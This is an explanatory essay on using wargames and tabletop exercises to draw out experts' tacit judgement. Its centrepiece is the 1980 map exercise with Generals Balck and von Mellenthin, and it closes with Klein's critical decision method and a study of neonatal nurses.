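# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises as a Way to Draw Out Experts' Tacit Judgement

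## What wargames, tabletop exercises and tacit knowledge are

A wargame is a simulated conflict or contest in which people's decisions change what happens next. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario, without troops, equipment or any real operation. Armies have used wargames since the early nineteenth century, mostly to train officers. Governments and companies now use both methods to rehearse for crises and try out plans.

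Most exercises are meant to teach the players, but some are run to learn from them. The organisers invite people with long experience, put them in a situation that demands a decision, and note what they do and say, hoping they will show knowledge they have never written down. This is a kind of elicitation, a planned procedure for getting knowledge or judgements from a person in a form that others can use. How much elicitation can achieve depends first on the sort of knowledge the person has.

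### Knowledge that people use but do not state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can act on but has not stated, and may be unable to state fully. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." In the standard example, people can pick out a face they know from among a million others but usually cannot say how they do it.

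Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explained the gap by how attention works. People rely on many small clues while focusing on what those clues add up to. A cyclist watches the road and pays no attention to the muscular corrections that keep the bicycle upright. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by that angle. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. A rider may even have "an entirely wrong" idea of how cycling works and still ride, so interviewing skilled people can be an unreliable way to learn a skill.

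The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary also found experimental evidence. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned. A critic, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 but accepted it in 1960. The subjects' behavior revealed information missing from their answers, which is the basic argument for watching experts act as well as asking them questions.

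Polanyi also observed that a pianist who concentrates on their fingers can paralyse the performance. Stopping an expert in mid-decision to ask about cues probably carries a similar risk, so it may be better to leave much of the questioning until afterwards.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks much tacit knowledge is not mysterious. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he recalls studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. Much of what they had to learn from one another was tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody was keeping a secret, or had not realised what the other person needed to know. The book under review, Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, calls this relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if someone put in the effort. The book also describes somatic tacit knowledge, which lies in the body, like balance on a bicycle. A third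 kind, collective tacit knowledge, belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. For instance, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can now foresee. Exercises call for a slightly different distinction, between knowledge that nobody has yet shared and knowledge that people struggle to put into words. This is because a scientist may be able to write out the rule for balancing a bicycle even when the cyclist cannot.

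A commander may know that a certain ford floods in March and that a neighbouring unit always reports late. A good question can draw out both facts, and they are as useful on paper as in the commander's head. The commander's sense of when a position has become hopeless is harder to pass on. An exercise can show that sense at work in a dozen situations, and the commander can offer reasons each time, but a novice who memorised the reasons would still not have the judgement. The organisers come away with examples and some of the cues, but not a complete rule.

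Nobody can tell in advance whether a piece of tacit knowledge can be put into words. As Collins points out, the different kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. The only way to find out is to work with the person who has the knowledge and try to draw it out a bit at a time.

### Why written reports lose it

Organisations already ask experienced people to write down what they know in handover notes and after-action reports, but these can leave out what seems obvious to the writer. Collins uses the term "mismatched saliences" for cases where an expert does not realise what the other person needs to know, and so does not think to mention it. This probably gets worse with experience, because more things seem obvious.

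Writers also tidy up how a decision was made. They turn a hunch, two false starts and a compromise with a colleague into an argument with a conclusion. This is not dishonest, and most readers want the argument, but the tidy version often records only the choice. "We withdrew behind the river at dusk" leaves out the hour the commander spent considering a counterattack, and the sound of engines to the north that led to the withdrawal. An officer who later faces a river at dusk but hears no engines cannot tell from this account whether the lesson applies.

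### From the Kriegsspiel to the tabletop exercise

The earliest German war games were relatives of chess. Pieces stood for infantry or cavalry, moved from square to square and left the board when an enemy took them. In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, published a very different game, which became known as the Kriegsspiel. Reisswitz credited his father with the invention, but Wintjes (2022), in *Kriegsspieler of the Month*, attributes this to reverence and regards the son as the actual inventor.

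The Kriegsspiel was played on accurate topographical maps. Players wrote orders, as they would in the field, and handed them to an umpire. The umpire judged how real troops would understand and carry out each order, moved the blocks for them, rolled dice for losses and placed on the map only the troops that both sides could see. According to the introductory page *What is Kriegsspiel?*, the players see the umpire's table after the battle, and a critique follows. Karl von Müffling, chief of the general staff, watched a demonstration and exclaimed that this was no game but "a school for war". According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), within weeks he had obtained a royal edict that ordered a set for every regiment.

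The rules then grew, and many players began to exploit them to win, at the expense of tactical realism, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting the umpire decide everything. This "free" Kriegsspiel was easier to learn and made use of what umpires knew. It worked well while the umpires were veterans of the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, whom players rarely challenged. Their successors had less credibility, and an umpire might give way to a player of higher rank. A free game therefore depends on the umpire's tacit knowledge as much as the players', and players' trust in an umpire does not prove that the rulings are right.

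The descendants vary a good deal. In *Building a Pipeline of Wargaming Talent* (2018), Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs the Center for Gaming at the American research organisation RAND, mentions three kinds: computerised games about tactics for junior service members, paper maps and counters for officers and experts who study whole theatres of war, and discussions in which senior decision-makers talk through an emerging crisis. A map exercise, like the one in which two German generals defended the Fulda region in 1980, keeps the map and unit markers but may be a planning problem with no live opponent. A tabletop exercise often has no map and consists mostly of conversation. For example, one player says what the United States would do and another answers for Russia.

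Specialists still disagree about what counts as a wargame (Bae 2022, *Forging Wargamers*), and it does not help that much of the craft stays inside the military universities and think tanks that practise it (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*). NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame by three elements: human players who make decisions, friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. By that definition, a discussion in which nobody's choice changes anything is not a wargame, so only some tabletop exercises qualify. The handbook also separates wargames from exercises that grade people on how closely they follow plans and procedures. This distinction matters for elicitation because a player who is following procedure reveals little of their own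 judgement.

### The parts of an exercise and the purposes it can serve

Whatever the format, an exercise meant to draw out knowledge needs the same parts, and a facilitator to run them:

- a scenario, meaning the starting situation, with enough detail to engage the players and not so much that it swamps them;
- roles, which oblige players to act for someone with particular aims and powers (in a workshop, by contrast, experts only give opinions about what might happen);
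- injects, meaning new information or events that the organisers give to players along the way;
- adjudication, which settles what results from the players' moves, by an expert's ruling, agreement among the players, a model or fixed rules;
- a record of what the players decided and why, and of the reasons for each ruling;
- a debrief, in which the players explain their decisions after play has ended.

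How tightly to build these parts depends on what the exercise is for. In an interview with UC Berkeley's Risk and Security Lab, Bartels sorted policy games into four groups by purpose. The groups depend on whether a game is about understanding a problem or working on solutions, and whether its results are for the people involved or must persuade people who were not there.

| | Results for those involved | Results that must persuade outsiders |
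|---|---|---|
| Understanding a problem | Exploring a system: what its parts are and how they interact | Comparing conditions: how decisions differ when the circumstances change |
| Working on solutions | Finding new options, much like brainstorming | Evaluating performance: a trial run of a plan or concept |

Evaluation is the best-known use of games in defence, though Bartels doubts that most games are of that type. Evaluation games are valuable because they expose bad side effects that the planners had missed, but a good run does not validate the plan.

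Games meant to draw out tacit knowledge fit best in the top left of the table. Designers who do not yet understand a system leave the rules loose so that players can say how they think it works. Tight rules make results easier to compare, but they leave little room for what the designer does not know, because players act in a world the designer has already described. Loose rules also carry a risk. Writing about role-playing games in military education, Bartels warns that players may come away with lessons that play has strongly reinforced and that "are not actually correct".

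### How an exercise is supposed to bring knowledge out

The case for games as a means of elicitation comes down to four claims, and evidence could count against each of them.

A concrete situation triggers recognition, so an expert who has little to say about river crossings in general may see at once what is wrong with a particular crossing on a map. This fits Polanyi's account, in which medical students learn to read lung X-rays by looking at them and cannot put what they learn into words. Researchers could test this fairly by asking some experts the general question, giving the situation to others with similar experience, and comparing which relevant considerations each group mentions.

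Forcing players to choose reveals their priorities. A player may call both a bridge and a town vital, but with one battalion left has to give one of them up. NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook lists scarce resources among the standard ways to create friction. Organisers can ask players to rank their priorities beforehand and compare the rankings with their choices. If the two always agree, a questionnaire would have revealed as much. Choices can also mislead. According to the handbook, some players refuse to decide at all because they fear being judged, and others presumably play safe for the same reason.

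When an opponent makes an unexpected move, or the facilitator asks "why not the northern road?", the player has to give reasons that a report would have left out. This is the weakest of the four claims, because a player can give a fluent but wrong answer, just as a cyclist can when asked about balance. A stated reason is more trustworthy if it predicts behaviour, which the facilitator can test by changing only the detail the player cited and seeing whether the player's choice changes.

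A record of a game makes it possible to compare players and runs, but Bartels told the Risk and Security Lab that methods of capturing data have changed little since the games of the 1950s and 1960s. In games about escalation, she said, the group's decision often differs from the average of its members' individual choices, so a record of only the group's decision can hide what the experts think. No two wargames are exactly alike, and a difference between two runs may come from the people, the dice or the order of events. David Banks notes in a summary of his wargaming research that games built on experts' own theories depend on experts applying those theories consistently, which is a strong assumption. Giving the same player the same problem twice, with different surface details, would be an easy way to check it.

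### Visible, correct and calibrated

Suppose that all four claims hold for some exercise. It has then made knowledge visible, and whether that knowledge is correct remains open.

An everyday example shows the difference. A woman who drives to work over a level crossing turns off before it one morning, and her passenger asks why. She says that lorries are waiting outside the dairy, and that when they wait there, the barriers are down. She is 90 per cent sure that the barriers are down now. The passenger has learned her rule and could use it.

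The passenger keeps a tally to check whether the rule is correct. The barriers were down on 30 of the 50 mornings with lorries outside the dairy, and on 10 of the 50 mornings without them, so the lorries are a real sign. If the barriers had also been down on 30 of the mornings without lorries, seeing lorries would not have helped her predict the barriers, however sincerely she believed in the rule.

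Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. The driver said 90 per cent and the barriers were down 60 per cent of the time, so she is overconfident, even though her cue is good. A driver who said 60 per cent would have been well calibrated, even if the lorries had no connection with the barriers.

Wargamers mostly claim the first of these properties and disclaim the others. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that wargames "are not predictive" and that their insights need further analysis by other means. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cautions against expecting a credible forecast of how a new weapon will perform. The Hoover Institution also denies that wargames predict what will happen in a conflict, but says that they can show why and how an outcome came about. That claim holds well enough for the course of the game, but the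 players' explanations of their choices need checking like any other testimony.

Checking experts' calibration requires them to state probabilities for many questions whose answers are known or soon will be, which is how researchers score their forecasts. Few games provide this, and a single game ends in one invented outcome, which can't be used to score a probability.

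## Two German generals defend the Fulda region on a map, 1980

From 19 to 22 May 1980 the BDM Corporation, an American defence contractor, hosted a conference in Virginia for two retired German generals, Hermann Balck and F. W. von Mellenthin. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military strength with that of rival powers, sponsored it. NATO expected to be outnumbered in any Soviet attack on West Germany, and the two men had spent much of the Second World War fighting stronger Soviet armies. The organisers questioned them at length and also gave them an American division to defend with on a map.

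Balck, who was 86, had commanded the 11th Panzer Division on the Chir River near Stalingrad in late 1942, and later a corps, an army and an army group. Von Mellenthin had been his chief of staff for much of that time. The panel that met them included William DePuy, a retired general and the main author of the US Army's 1976 field manual on how to fight; Lieutenant Generals Glenn Otis and Paul Gorman, who had both commanded divisions in Germany; and James Dunnigan, who ran a company that published wargames. DePuy wrote the account of the conference, BDM Corporation's *Generals Balck and von Mellenthin on Tactics* (1980).

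### The map and the three phases

The organisers covered 1:50,000 Defense Department maps (two centimetres to the kilometre) with clear acetate so that players could draw boundaries and obstacles. Each marker stood for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, and carried colour-coded model vehicles. The markers represented the fighting units of V Corps, the American force that guarded this stretch of the East German border, and of the Soviet 1st Guards Tank Army. Templates showed the range of each weapon.

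The exercise had three phases. In the first, a light covering force near the border slowed the attackers and found out where their main thrust was going. The second was the battle for the main defensive positions, and the third was the first big counterattack. In each phase, the players explained their plan, predicted what would happen and discussed factors that might affect the result, such as terrain and the balance of forces. BDM taped the discussion and photographed the markers.

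DePuy names no Soviet commander and mentions no dice or umpire, so the Soviet divisions seem to have done roughly what the generals expected. That makes the exercise closer to a planning problem than to a wargame in NATO's sense, where players have to respond to the consequences of their decisions. Most of the pressure on the generals came from the Americans' questions.

### The generals' plan

On the morning of 20 May the Americans briefed the generals on the 3rd Armored Division. It had eleven battalions of tanks and mechanised infantry, supported by cavalry, artillery and attack helicopters. Its 325 tanks nearly astounded the generals, because Balck's division in Russia usually had about 25. The generals' orders were to "defend forward", which meant fighting as close to the border as possible to keep Soviet forces out of West Germany's political and industrial heartland.

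The two men talked privately over the map. Von Mellenthin told the Americans that it would not take long, since in Russia they normally had about five minutes for such decisions. Then they set out their markers and explained the plan.

Cavalry would fight the covering battle. Behind the cavalry, two brigades of three battalions each would hold the southern three quarters of the sector, with heavy support from artillery and aircraft. The generals left the northern quarter open. The Autobahn from Kassel to Frankfurt ran through this gap, and they expected a Soviet tank division to drive down it towards Alsfeld and Giessen. The division's apparent success would tempt the Soviet command to send a second one behind it. The remaining five battalions would wait just north of Lauterbach until the attackers had passed Alsfeld, then strike the rear of the first division and the front of the second.

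The generals warned that this would take strong nerves, above all from the corps commander. Von Mellenthin added that no division commander could try it alone, because it had to fit the corps commander's concept.

Otis and the other Americans asked whether it was wise to let a Soviet tank division loose in the heavily populated country north of Frankfurt. At first the generals replied that the farther the enemy went, the better the chance of destroying him. After more discussion they agreed, with evident regret, to put a force across the Autobahn near Alsfeld. They took two battalions for it from the brigades holding the front and none from the counterattack force. Otis also doubted that two weak brigades could cover 20 kilometres. Balck said he would rely on artillery there.

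### What the two battalions reveal

Von Mellenthin also stated the principle behind the plan: "We favored small forces along the front lines", with the tanks concentrated far back for counterattacks against the enemy's flank and rear. An officer who knew only this principle would not know where to take two battalions from if somebody demanded them for a third job. He could take one from each force, or both from the reserve, which was idle at that point, and either choice would fit the principle.

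The generals instead cut the holding force from six battalions to four, on a front that already looked too weak to an officer who had served there. They accepted a greater risk that the front would break so that they could counterattack. Their statement of principle doesn't mention this trade-off.

This single choice has more than one explanation. The generals may have thought that five battalions was the least that could destroy the Soviet force on the road. If so, their choice depended on the size of that force and does not show a general preference. The panel could have tested this by asking for a third battalion and then a fourth, or by making the Soviet column smaller, until the generals drew on the reserve, but DePuy records no such question.

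The Americans' objection also showed that the generals' plan had ignored the people living in the area. Balck said later in the conference that towards the end of the war the army had been "very much hampered" because it could not let the Russians into areas where Germans lived. He had met this difficulty before, yet he still planned as though he were defending empty steppe. A written plan would probably have had the same gap, and it took someone who knew the district to notice it.

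### Gorman's plan beside theirs

That afternoon Gorman deployed the 8th Mechanized Division, which he had once commanded, in the southern part of the V Corps area. He expected the enemy either to ignore his sector or to attack around Fulda, where the ground was flatter. Three battalions would block the way at Fulda, and four more would give ground slowly in the forested hills to the south. Another four would wait south of Fulda to hit the flank of the stalled attack, or go north to help the 3rd Armored Division if no large attack came.

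| Battalions assigned to | The Germans' first plan | The Germans' revised plan | Gorman's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the front | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Blocking the route left for the enemy | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Counterattacking | 5 | 5 | 4 |

DePuy called the similarity "remarkable", and Balck told Gorman that they were "brothers under the skin". Both plans held most of the sector with a small force, left the enemy an inviting way in and kept a large reserve ready to attack. The one significant difference DePuy saw was that the Germans wanted the enemy to keep advancing, while Gorman meant to stop him in front of Fulda.

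The comparison cannot show that German and American experts reach the same answer independently. Gorman had a different division on different ground, which he knew from his own command. He sat on the panel and played second, so he had probably heard the Germans' plan, although DePuy does not say he watched them make it. He had also helped write the American doctrine under discussion. A fair test would have had several officers from each army plan the defense of the same sector separately, before seeing one another's plans. DePuy mentions in his introduction that Otis also presented a defensive concept, but the report gives no details. If Otis used the 3rd Armored Division's sector, his plan would have made a better comparison than Gorman's.

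That afternoon, the Germans praised Gorman's plan and then suggested that he hold back one more battalion. This would have given him a reserve of five battalions out of eleven, the same share as in their own plan. Their suggestion is more useful than the general resemblance because it was the second time that day they had favoured a large reserve, this time in someone else's plan and on different terrain. That makes a stable preference more likely.

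Balck also asked how the Russians would react to Gorman's obstacles, and answered that they would probably leave their machines behind and advance on foot. Gorman replied that his artillery would then "have a field day". In briefly playing the enemy, Balck made a specific prediction that his own plan had not required, and a live opponent could have drawn out many more such predictions.

### From twenty hours of tape to a report

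The conference produced more than twenty hours of audio tape. BDM turned the tapes into a transcript of 155 typed pages, dated 18 August 1980, and consulted some of the participants where the discussion was ambiguous. DePuy used the transcript to write a summary of about 55 pages, arranged by theme and dated December 1980.

The tapes preserved the order of the talk and the speakers' own words, and the photographs showed what people were pointing at. Neither helps with the most interesting few minutes, when the generals talked privately over the map. DePuy reports the plan they reached but not what they said. An organiser today would ask them to think aloud, or would record them and go through the tape with them afterwards.

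Typing made the material searchable and easy to cite, but probably lost some of the content. The twenty hours fill 155 pages, or nearly eight minutes a page, while a typed page takes perhaps two or three minutes to read aloud. Translation between German and English and pauses while players moved markers explain part of the difference, but some talk may also have been left out.

Going back to the participants can clarify a remark that makes no sense on the page, but it can also replace what someone meant in May with what seemed sensible in August, because people forget their reasons and remember them as tidier than they were. DePuy's report does not identify the people BDM consulted or the passages that were reconstructed. Square brackets mark some additions, as when Balck speaks of withdrawing to "the last line" and an editor adds that this is presumably a line to the rear.

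DePuy then grouped the generals' remarks by subject, regardless of the day they were made. This puts everything they said about antitank guns in one place, but it hides which remarks came before the map exercise and which came after. Readers need that order to judge whether the exercise drew out knowledge. DePuy's footnotes partly make up for this by giving transcript pages. The discussion of Gorman's plan is on pages 41 to 45, and Balck's remark about areas where Germans lived is on page 102. DePuy prints that remark next to the decision about the two battalions, but Balck made it much later and may not have had it in mind at the map.

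The summary also mixes the generals' reasons with DePuy's guesses at them. He admitted to a strong temptation "to put words in their mouths", and a few pages later he wrote that they "must also have believed" that only major successes could solve their problem. He may have been right, but no quotation from them supports this. Von Mellenthin reviewed the report and said that the tactical lessons "came out very well". His approval makes serious misreporting unlikely, though he had been treated with great respect as a guest and was not a severe critic.

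DePuy recorded some behaviour that a transcript alone would barely have shown. When he asked how detailed the plan for the Chir had been, von Mellenthin wanted Balck to answer, and DePuy noticed that von Mellenthin habitually deferred to Balck in this way. DePuy thought watching the two work as commander and chief of staff was "worth 10,000 words of description".

### What Balck had already said in interviews

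Battelle's Columbus Laboratories, an American research organisation, had published two long interviews with Balck the year before. The interviews allow a rough comparison between asking him questions and giving him a problem.

In *Translation of Taped Conversation with General Hermann Balck, 13 April 1979* (Balck, 1979), Balck criticised Field Marshal Model for tying troops to fixed positions. He said that if he had six battalions of armoured infantry, he would hold them in reserve rather than put them into the defensive line, and throw the enemy out when it attacked. At the map in 1980, he and von Mellenthin put six of their eleven battalions into the line. This does not flatly contradict the interview, since the American division was a different force with orders to defend forward. But the rule from the interview gives little idea of how he would divide that division. The map exercise supplied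 the numbers, and it became clear which one he would protect when the Americans objected.

The interview drew out Balck's knowledge of dummy minefields better than the map exercise did. In *Translation of Taped Conversation with General Hermann Balck, 12 January 1979* (Balck, 1979), a question about whether Soviet troops could move freely despite air attacks led him to describe how he had slowed the Americans in eastern France in 1944. He formed sick soldiers into minelaying battalions and controlled all the minefields from his own headquarters, because troops left to themselves put mines wherever they feel safer. The dummies contained a little metal to set off detectors. He claimed that 1,000 real mines with 50,000 fakes worked almost as well as 50,000 real ones, as long as an enemy who grew bold hit a few real ones.

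In 1980 Gorman's plan reminded him of the subject. He recommended 1,000 live mines and perhaps 5,000 dummies, or "possibly only dummies", and said anyone could lay them. The map prompted the idea when it was relevant, but he described less of the method and left out the warning about real mines, which a follow-up question might have recovered.

The third subject is air support. The Battelle interviewer asked Balck whether five times as many attack aircraft would have let him achieve a great deal more. Balck said he did not think so, because he generally achieved what he was supposed to. At the 1980 conference, von Mellenthin said they could not make the counterattack on the map without help from the air force. The question was now whether five particular battalions could reach a Soviet flank, and answering it revealed a dependence on air support that Balck had not mentioned. However, the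 two men may also have viewed air support differently. Von Mellenthin also recalled that Allied aircraft had stopped all daytime movement in Normandy.

At a Battelle conference a year earlier, von Mellenthin had tried a method between an interview and a map exercise. In *Armored Warfare in World War II* (von Mellenthin, 1979), he preferred to build the discussion around real battles, with a panel asking questions about each. A remembered battle is as concrete as a map problem and much richer in detail. But the speaker knows how it ended and has usually told the story before, whereas nobody had a ready story about defending Lauterbach with 325 tanks.

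When Balck came to BDM, however, he had already discussed much of the same material on tape in 1979 and was publishing his war diary. Much of what he told the panel was therefore no longer tacit, so it is hard to credit the map exercise with drawing out anything except his choices on the map.

### How far to trust the testimony

DePuy had a stake in what the German generals said. Herbert (1988), in *Deciding What Has to Be Done*, a US Army study, describes the 1976 field manual as the personal project of DePuy and the generals under him. The manual set out the "active defense", which relied on good intelligence, rapid concentration and carefully executed counterattacks. Critics said the doctrine depended too much on wearing the enemy down, and some wanted NATO to copy the tactics Germany had used in Russia. It suited DePuy that two masters of those tactics agreed with Gorman, his co-author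 on the manual. DePuy's report uses Gorman's plan to argue that people misunderstood the active defense. But he also printed exchanges that went against American practice, with page references, so a reader can separate much of the evidence from his conclusions.

The organisers of the Battelle interviews had interests too. Chuck Spinney, who hosts the transcripts online, writes that the interviews grew out of work by American military reformers already interested in manoeuvre warfare and close air support. The Air Force office in charge of the A-10, an aircraft built to attack ground forces, funded the project.

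The interviewers also passed one general's opinion on to the next in some of their questions. Balck had told them that friction between air and ground forces had no bureaucratic solution. Three months later the interviewer asked Heinz Gaedcke, Balck's former chief of staff in Hungary, for his view of the idea that there are "no bureaucratic solutions". Gaedcke (1979), in *Translation of Taped Conversation with Lieutenant General Heinz Gaedcke, 12 April 1979*, replied that this was "entirely correct". Because he was answering a leading question, his reply can't be treated as independent agreement with Balck.

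Balck's remarks about "prairie people" show how a useful observation can turn into a bad theory. DePuy asked whether Soviet troops had attacked in rigid formations or used the terrain for cover. Balck said they did both, sometimes well and sometimes badly, and that speed could replace cover. Pressed further, he divided nations into types. Prairie peoples, he said, such as the Hungarians and some in Asia, attacked in open formations and had no place in modern war, while mountain peoples adapted to the ground. When asked, he said the Soviets were "partially" prairie people.

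The first answer is the kind an eyewitness can offer. The theory rests only on Balck's confidence, and it fits badly with von Mellenthin's statement that the Russians were often very skilful in using terrain. In January 1979 Balck had also given a competing explanation, blaming the collapse of a Hungarian army on weak political motivation and poor handling by German commanders, both of which a historian could at least investigate.

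He contradicted himself on other points that mattered to the 1980 plan. The plan depended on Soviet forces falling apart when something unexpected hit them, but in January 1979 he had said that surprise had little to do with Russian collapses. He also said then that nobody could understand the Russian mentality, yet in April he said that a commander had to understand Russian psychology to choose the right tactics.

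Balck also told Dunnigan that Soviet habits of command would not change, because no army can separate itself from its founding principles. Andrew Marshall, the director of Net Assessment, quoted this line when he sent out the report in March 1981. Yet Balck had said in 1979 that the Russians of the Second World War "were not the same people at all" as those he had fought in the First. He had also said that he could break up a Soviet tank army on the Chir only because its commanders were still untrained, and that Soviet commanders were better the next year. If so, his best evidence for the counterattack came from a weakness that the Soviet army had started to correct by 1943.

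In 1979 Balck said that giving tanks and infantry separate assignments was "a sin against the essence of tactics". In 1980 he said he had tried to avoid combining them because it caused disorder. The statements may be compatible if he meant that a division commander should coordinate separate tank and infantry units. DePuy offers a similar reading, noting that Balck's whole division had less than one full battalion of tanks. Translation may also have made the statements sound more opposed. But someone who heard only the 1979 session would have come away sure that Balck held one view, and someone who heard only the 1980 session would have been just as sure that he held the opposite.

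Historians have more general doubts about this kind of witness. Ronald Smelser and Edward Davies argue in *The Myth of the Eastern Front* (2008) that former German officers gave American readers a flattering account of their war, which blamed the defeat of a skilled and honourable army on superior enemy numbers and Hitler's meddling and left out the army's part in mass crimes. Many of these officers wrote studies for the US Army's Historical Division after the war. Balck chose not to, but parts of his interviews resemble their account. He blamed the failure before Moscow on tank production, said that three or four properly organised heavy tank divisions would certainly have taken Leningrad, and described the Russians as slow and passive.

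The Americans could check little of this independently. Battelle took its biography of Balck from von Mellenthin's books, so Balck's reputation as a commander rested partly on the word of his own chief of staff. Von Mellenthin told the BDM panel that 24 German tanks had once destroyed 72 Soviet ones without losing a man. Balck had given good reasons to distrust such figures. He said that he went to count the 1,100 enemy dead claimed in one report and found perhaps 50, and that when three guns fired at one tank, each would claim it.

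This weakens the case that the generals were right to protect their reserve when the Americans challenged them, though it doesn't change the fact that they did. Their belief in the counterattack deserves more weight than their opinions about national character, because it came from many real battles in which they saw the results within hours. But those battles took place on open steppe against an army of the 1940s. DePuy himself pointed out that two or three withdrawals as large as Balck's in Russia would have lost the war in western Europe. The plan never faced an attack, and the generals gave no probabilities for their forecasts, so the exercise tested neither their accuracy nor their calibration.

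### Fingerspitzengefühl

The Americans at the conference admired their guests' *Fingerspitzengefühl*, or "fingertip feeling", which DePuy explained as "an instinctive sixth sense for terrain and tactics". When he asked Balck how many German generals in a hundred had possessed it, Balck said, "Three or four, but they were unrecognized."

The term describes a commander's tacit knowledge well, but the conference had no test for that knowledge. DePuy credited Gorman with the gift because of a plan that no enemy had opposed. When Phillip Karber, another questioner, asked Balck whether he had noticed anything in peacetime that marked out a competent wartime leader, Balck said no, except by accident. If he was right, a peacetime map exercise is a poor way to find the three or four.

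The speed of the generals' decision is just as hard to interpret. DePuy wrote that they arrayed their forces in a very short time. Experts who recognise a situation and know what to do would be expected to act that fast, but the generals may also have been applying an old solution to new ground. On the Chir, too, weak forces had held the front while Balck's tanks waited to hit whatever broke through. Balck had warned against reusing a solution in 1979, when he said that every fixed scheme was wrong and that a commander should never do the same thing twice. A second map problem, on terrain where the Chir method would fail, could have shown whether he adapted or repeated himself.

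Some of the knowledge that made the method work was shared between the generals and their subordinates. Balck said that on the Chir he could send a division into an attack with a one-sentence order. How much he explained depended on the subordinate, and for an intelligent officer "a word was sufficient". He credited a century-old tradition of training subordinates to act on their own understanding of the situation. The Germans called the practice *Auftragstaktik*, which means giving a subordinate a mission and letting him choose how to carry it out. This resembles what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. The conference could record a description of it, but reading that description would not give an American officer subordinates who understood a one-sentence order.

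### What the Army did with it

About thirty people from government and the research community attended the last day, and the generals impressed them deeply. Much of the discussion was about whether American officers could match them. General Blanchard, who had commanded the US Army in Europe, thought they could, and said that *Auftragstaktik* deserved emphasis in American training. DePuy was more cautious about the tactics, judging that the Germans' bolder plan would "probably be a disaster" under average commanders. In his report, he calls for careful thought about the generals' ideas but recommends no specific change in doctrine.

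Marshall distributed the report as part of a wider research programme on how the Soviet army fought and how to counter its offensives. The effect on doctrine is hard to isolate, because Americans had been arguing about German methods for years before the conference. DePuy's manual did not last, and Herbert says it mattered to the doctrine that replaced it, AirLand Battle, largely because of the criticism it provoked.

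The clearest later link is to the Marine Corps. Slightly East of New's *Fighting on the Eastern Front, 1942* (2022), a blog post that recommends the transcripts, says the German blitzkrieg heavily influenced the Corps's doctrine of manoeuvre warfare. It describes the interviewed officers as among the most skilled practitioners of that style of warfare. But this influence came from German tactics in general, which the Marines could also have studied in von Mellenthin's books. Only the choice about the two battalions was unique to the map exercise, and it takes up a few lines of DePuy's report.

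## Reconstructing nurses' decisions after the event

The American panel of 1980 watched two generals protect their reserve but never found out what would have made them give it up. Later in the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, an interview that asks for this kind of detail. The interviewer takes an experienced person back through one difficult incident several times, asking more pointed questions on each pass. Klein's group first used it with fire commanders, and then with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and nurses. Those interviews covered real incidents, but interviewers can ask the same questions after an exercise.

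### The interview, step by step

The first step is to choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, recommend a hard one, because experts handle routine cases automatically and have little to say about them. A completely new problem is also unsuitable because it turns the expert into a novice. The most useful incidents lie in between, where someone with less experience might have failed. They also prefer incidents from the previous three months.

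The expert then tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible, so that the expert chooses what to emphasize. Afterwards, the expert and interviewer build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment. Next, the interviewer marks the decision points, the moments when a different course of action was possible, even if the expert never considered one. The detailed questions, called probes, begin only after this. Most of the sample probes below come from the guide for fire commanders.

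| What the interviewer is after | Sample probe |
|---|---|
| Cues | What information did you have, and how did you get it? |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve at this point? |
| Options | What else did you consider, and how did you choose? |
| Past cases | What is the most similar incident you remember, and how did it differ? |
| Errors | Where would a less experienced officer be most likely to go wrong? |
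| Confidence | How sure were you of the information: low, medium or high? |
| What if | What might have happened if you had not taken this action? |

One fire chief described a tanker of jet fuel that had overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp in the morning rush hour, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it. He had never fought a tanker fire. When he saw that the tank had split lengthwise, he "breathed a sigh of relief", because an explosion was less likely than if it had broken in half. He kept his crew back until streams of water were in place to protect them. Later, a storm sewer behind him burst into flame. He realised that fuel had got into the sewers and that he could not direct both operations, so he called another alarm and put the next chief who arrived in charge of the sewer fire.

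An interviewer would mark the order to hold the crew back as a decision point, and the sewer fire as a change in how the chief understood the situation. The direction of the split is a cue that an official report could easily omit. A good "what if" question would be what he would have done had the tank broken in half, because his answer would show how much his decision depended on that cue.

Klein's theory of expert decisions shaped these questions. His fire commanders rarely reported comparing options. They said they recognised a situation as typical and a workable action came to mind with it, which Klein calls a recognition-primed decision. But Klein and MacGregor say their analysis of decision points was largely inferential, so an analyst who expects recognition may find it too readily. Because interviewees were less conscious of the cues behind recognition-primed decisions, Klein and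 MacGregor also found those cues especially hard to obtain, which means the interview works least well on the most deeply tacit knowledge.

### What the neonatal nurses noticed

The best-known use of the method is Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter's *Critical Decision Method* (1993), a study of nurses who care for premature and very ill newborns. Infection can kill these babies quickly. Experienced nurses sometimes warned of it before laboratory tests confirmed it, which they tended to attribute to intuition. The grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan to turn interviews with highly proficient nurses into a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have experienced and novice nurses evaluate it.

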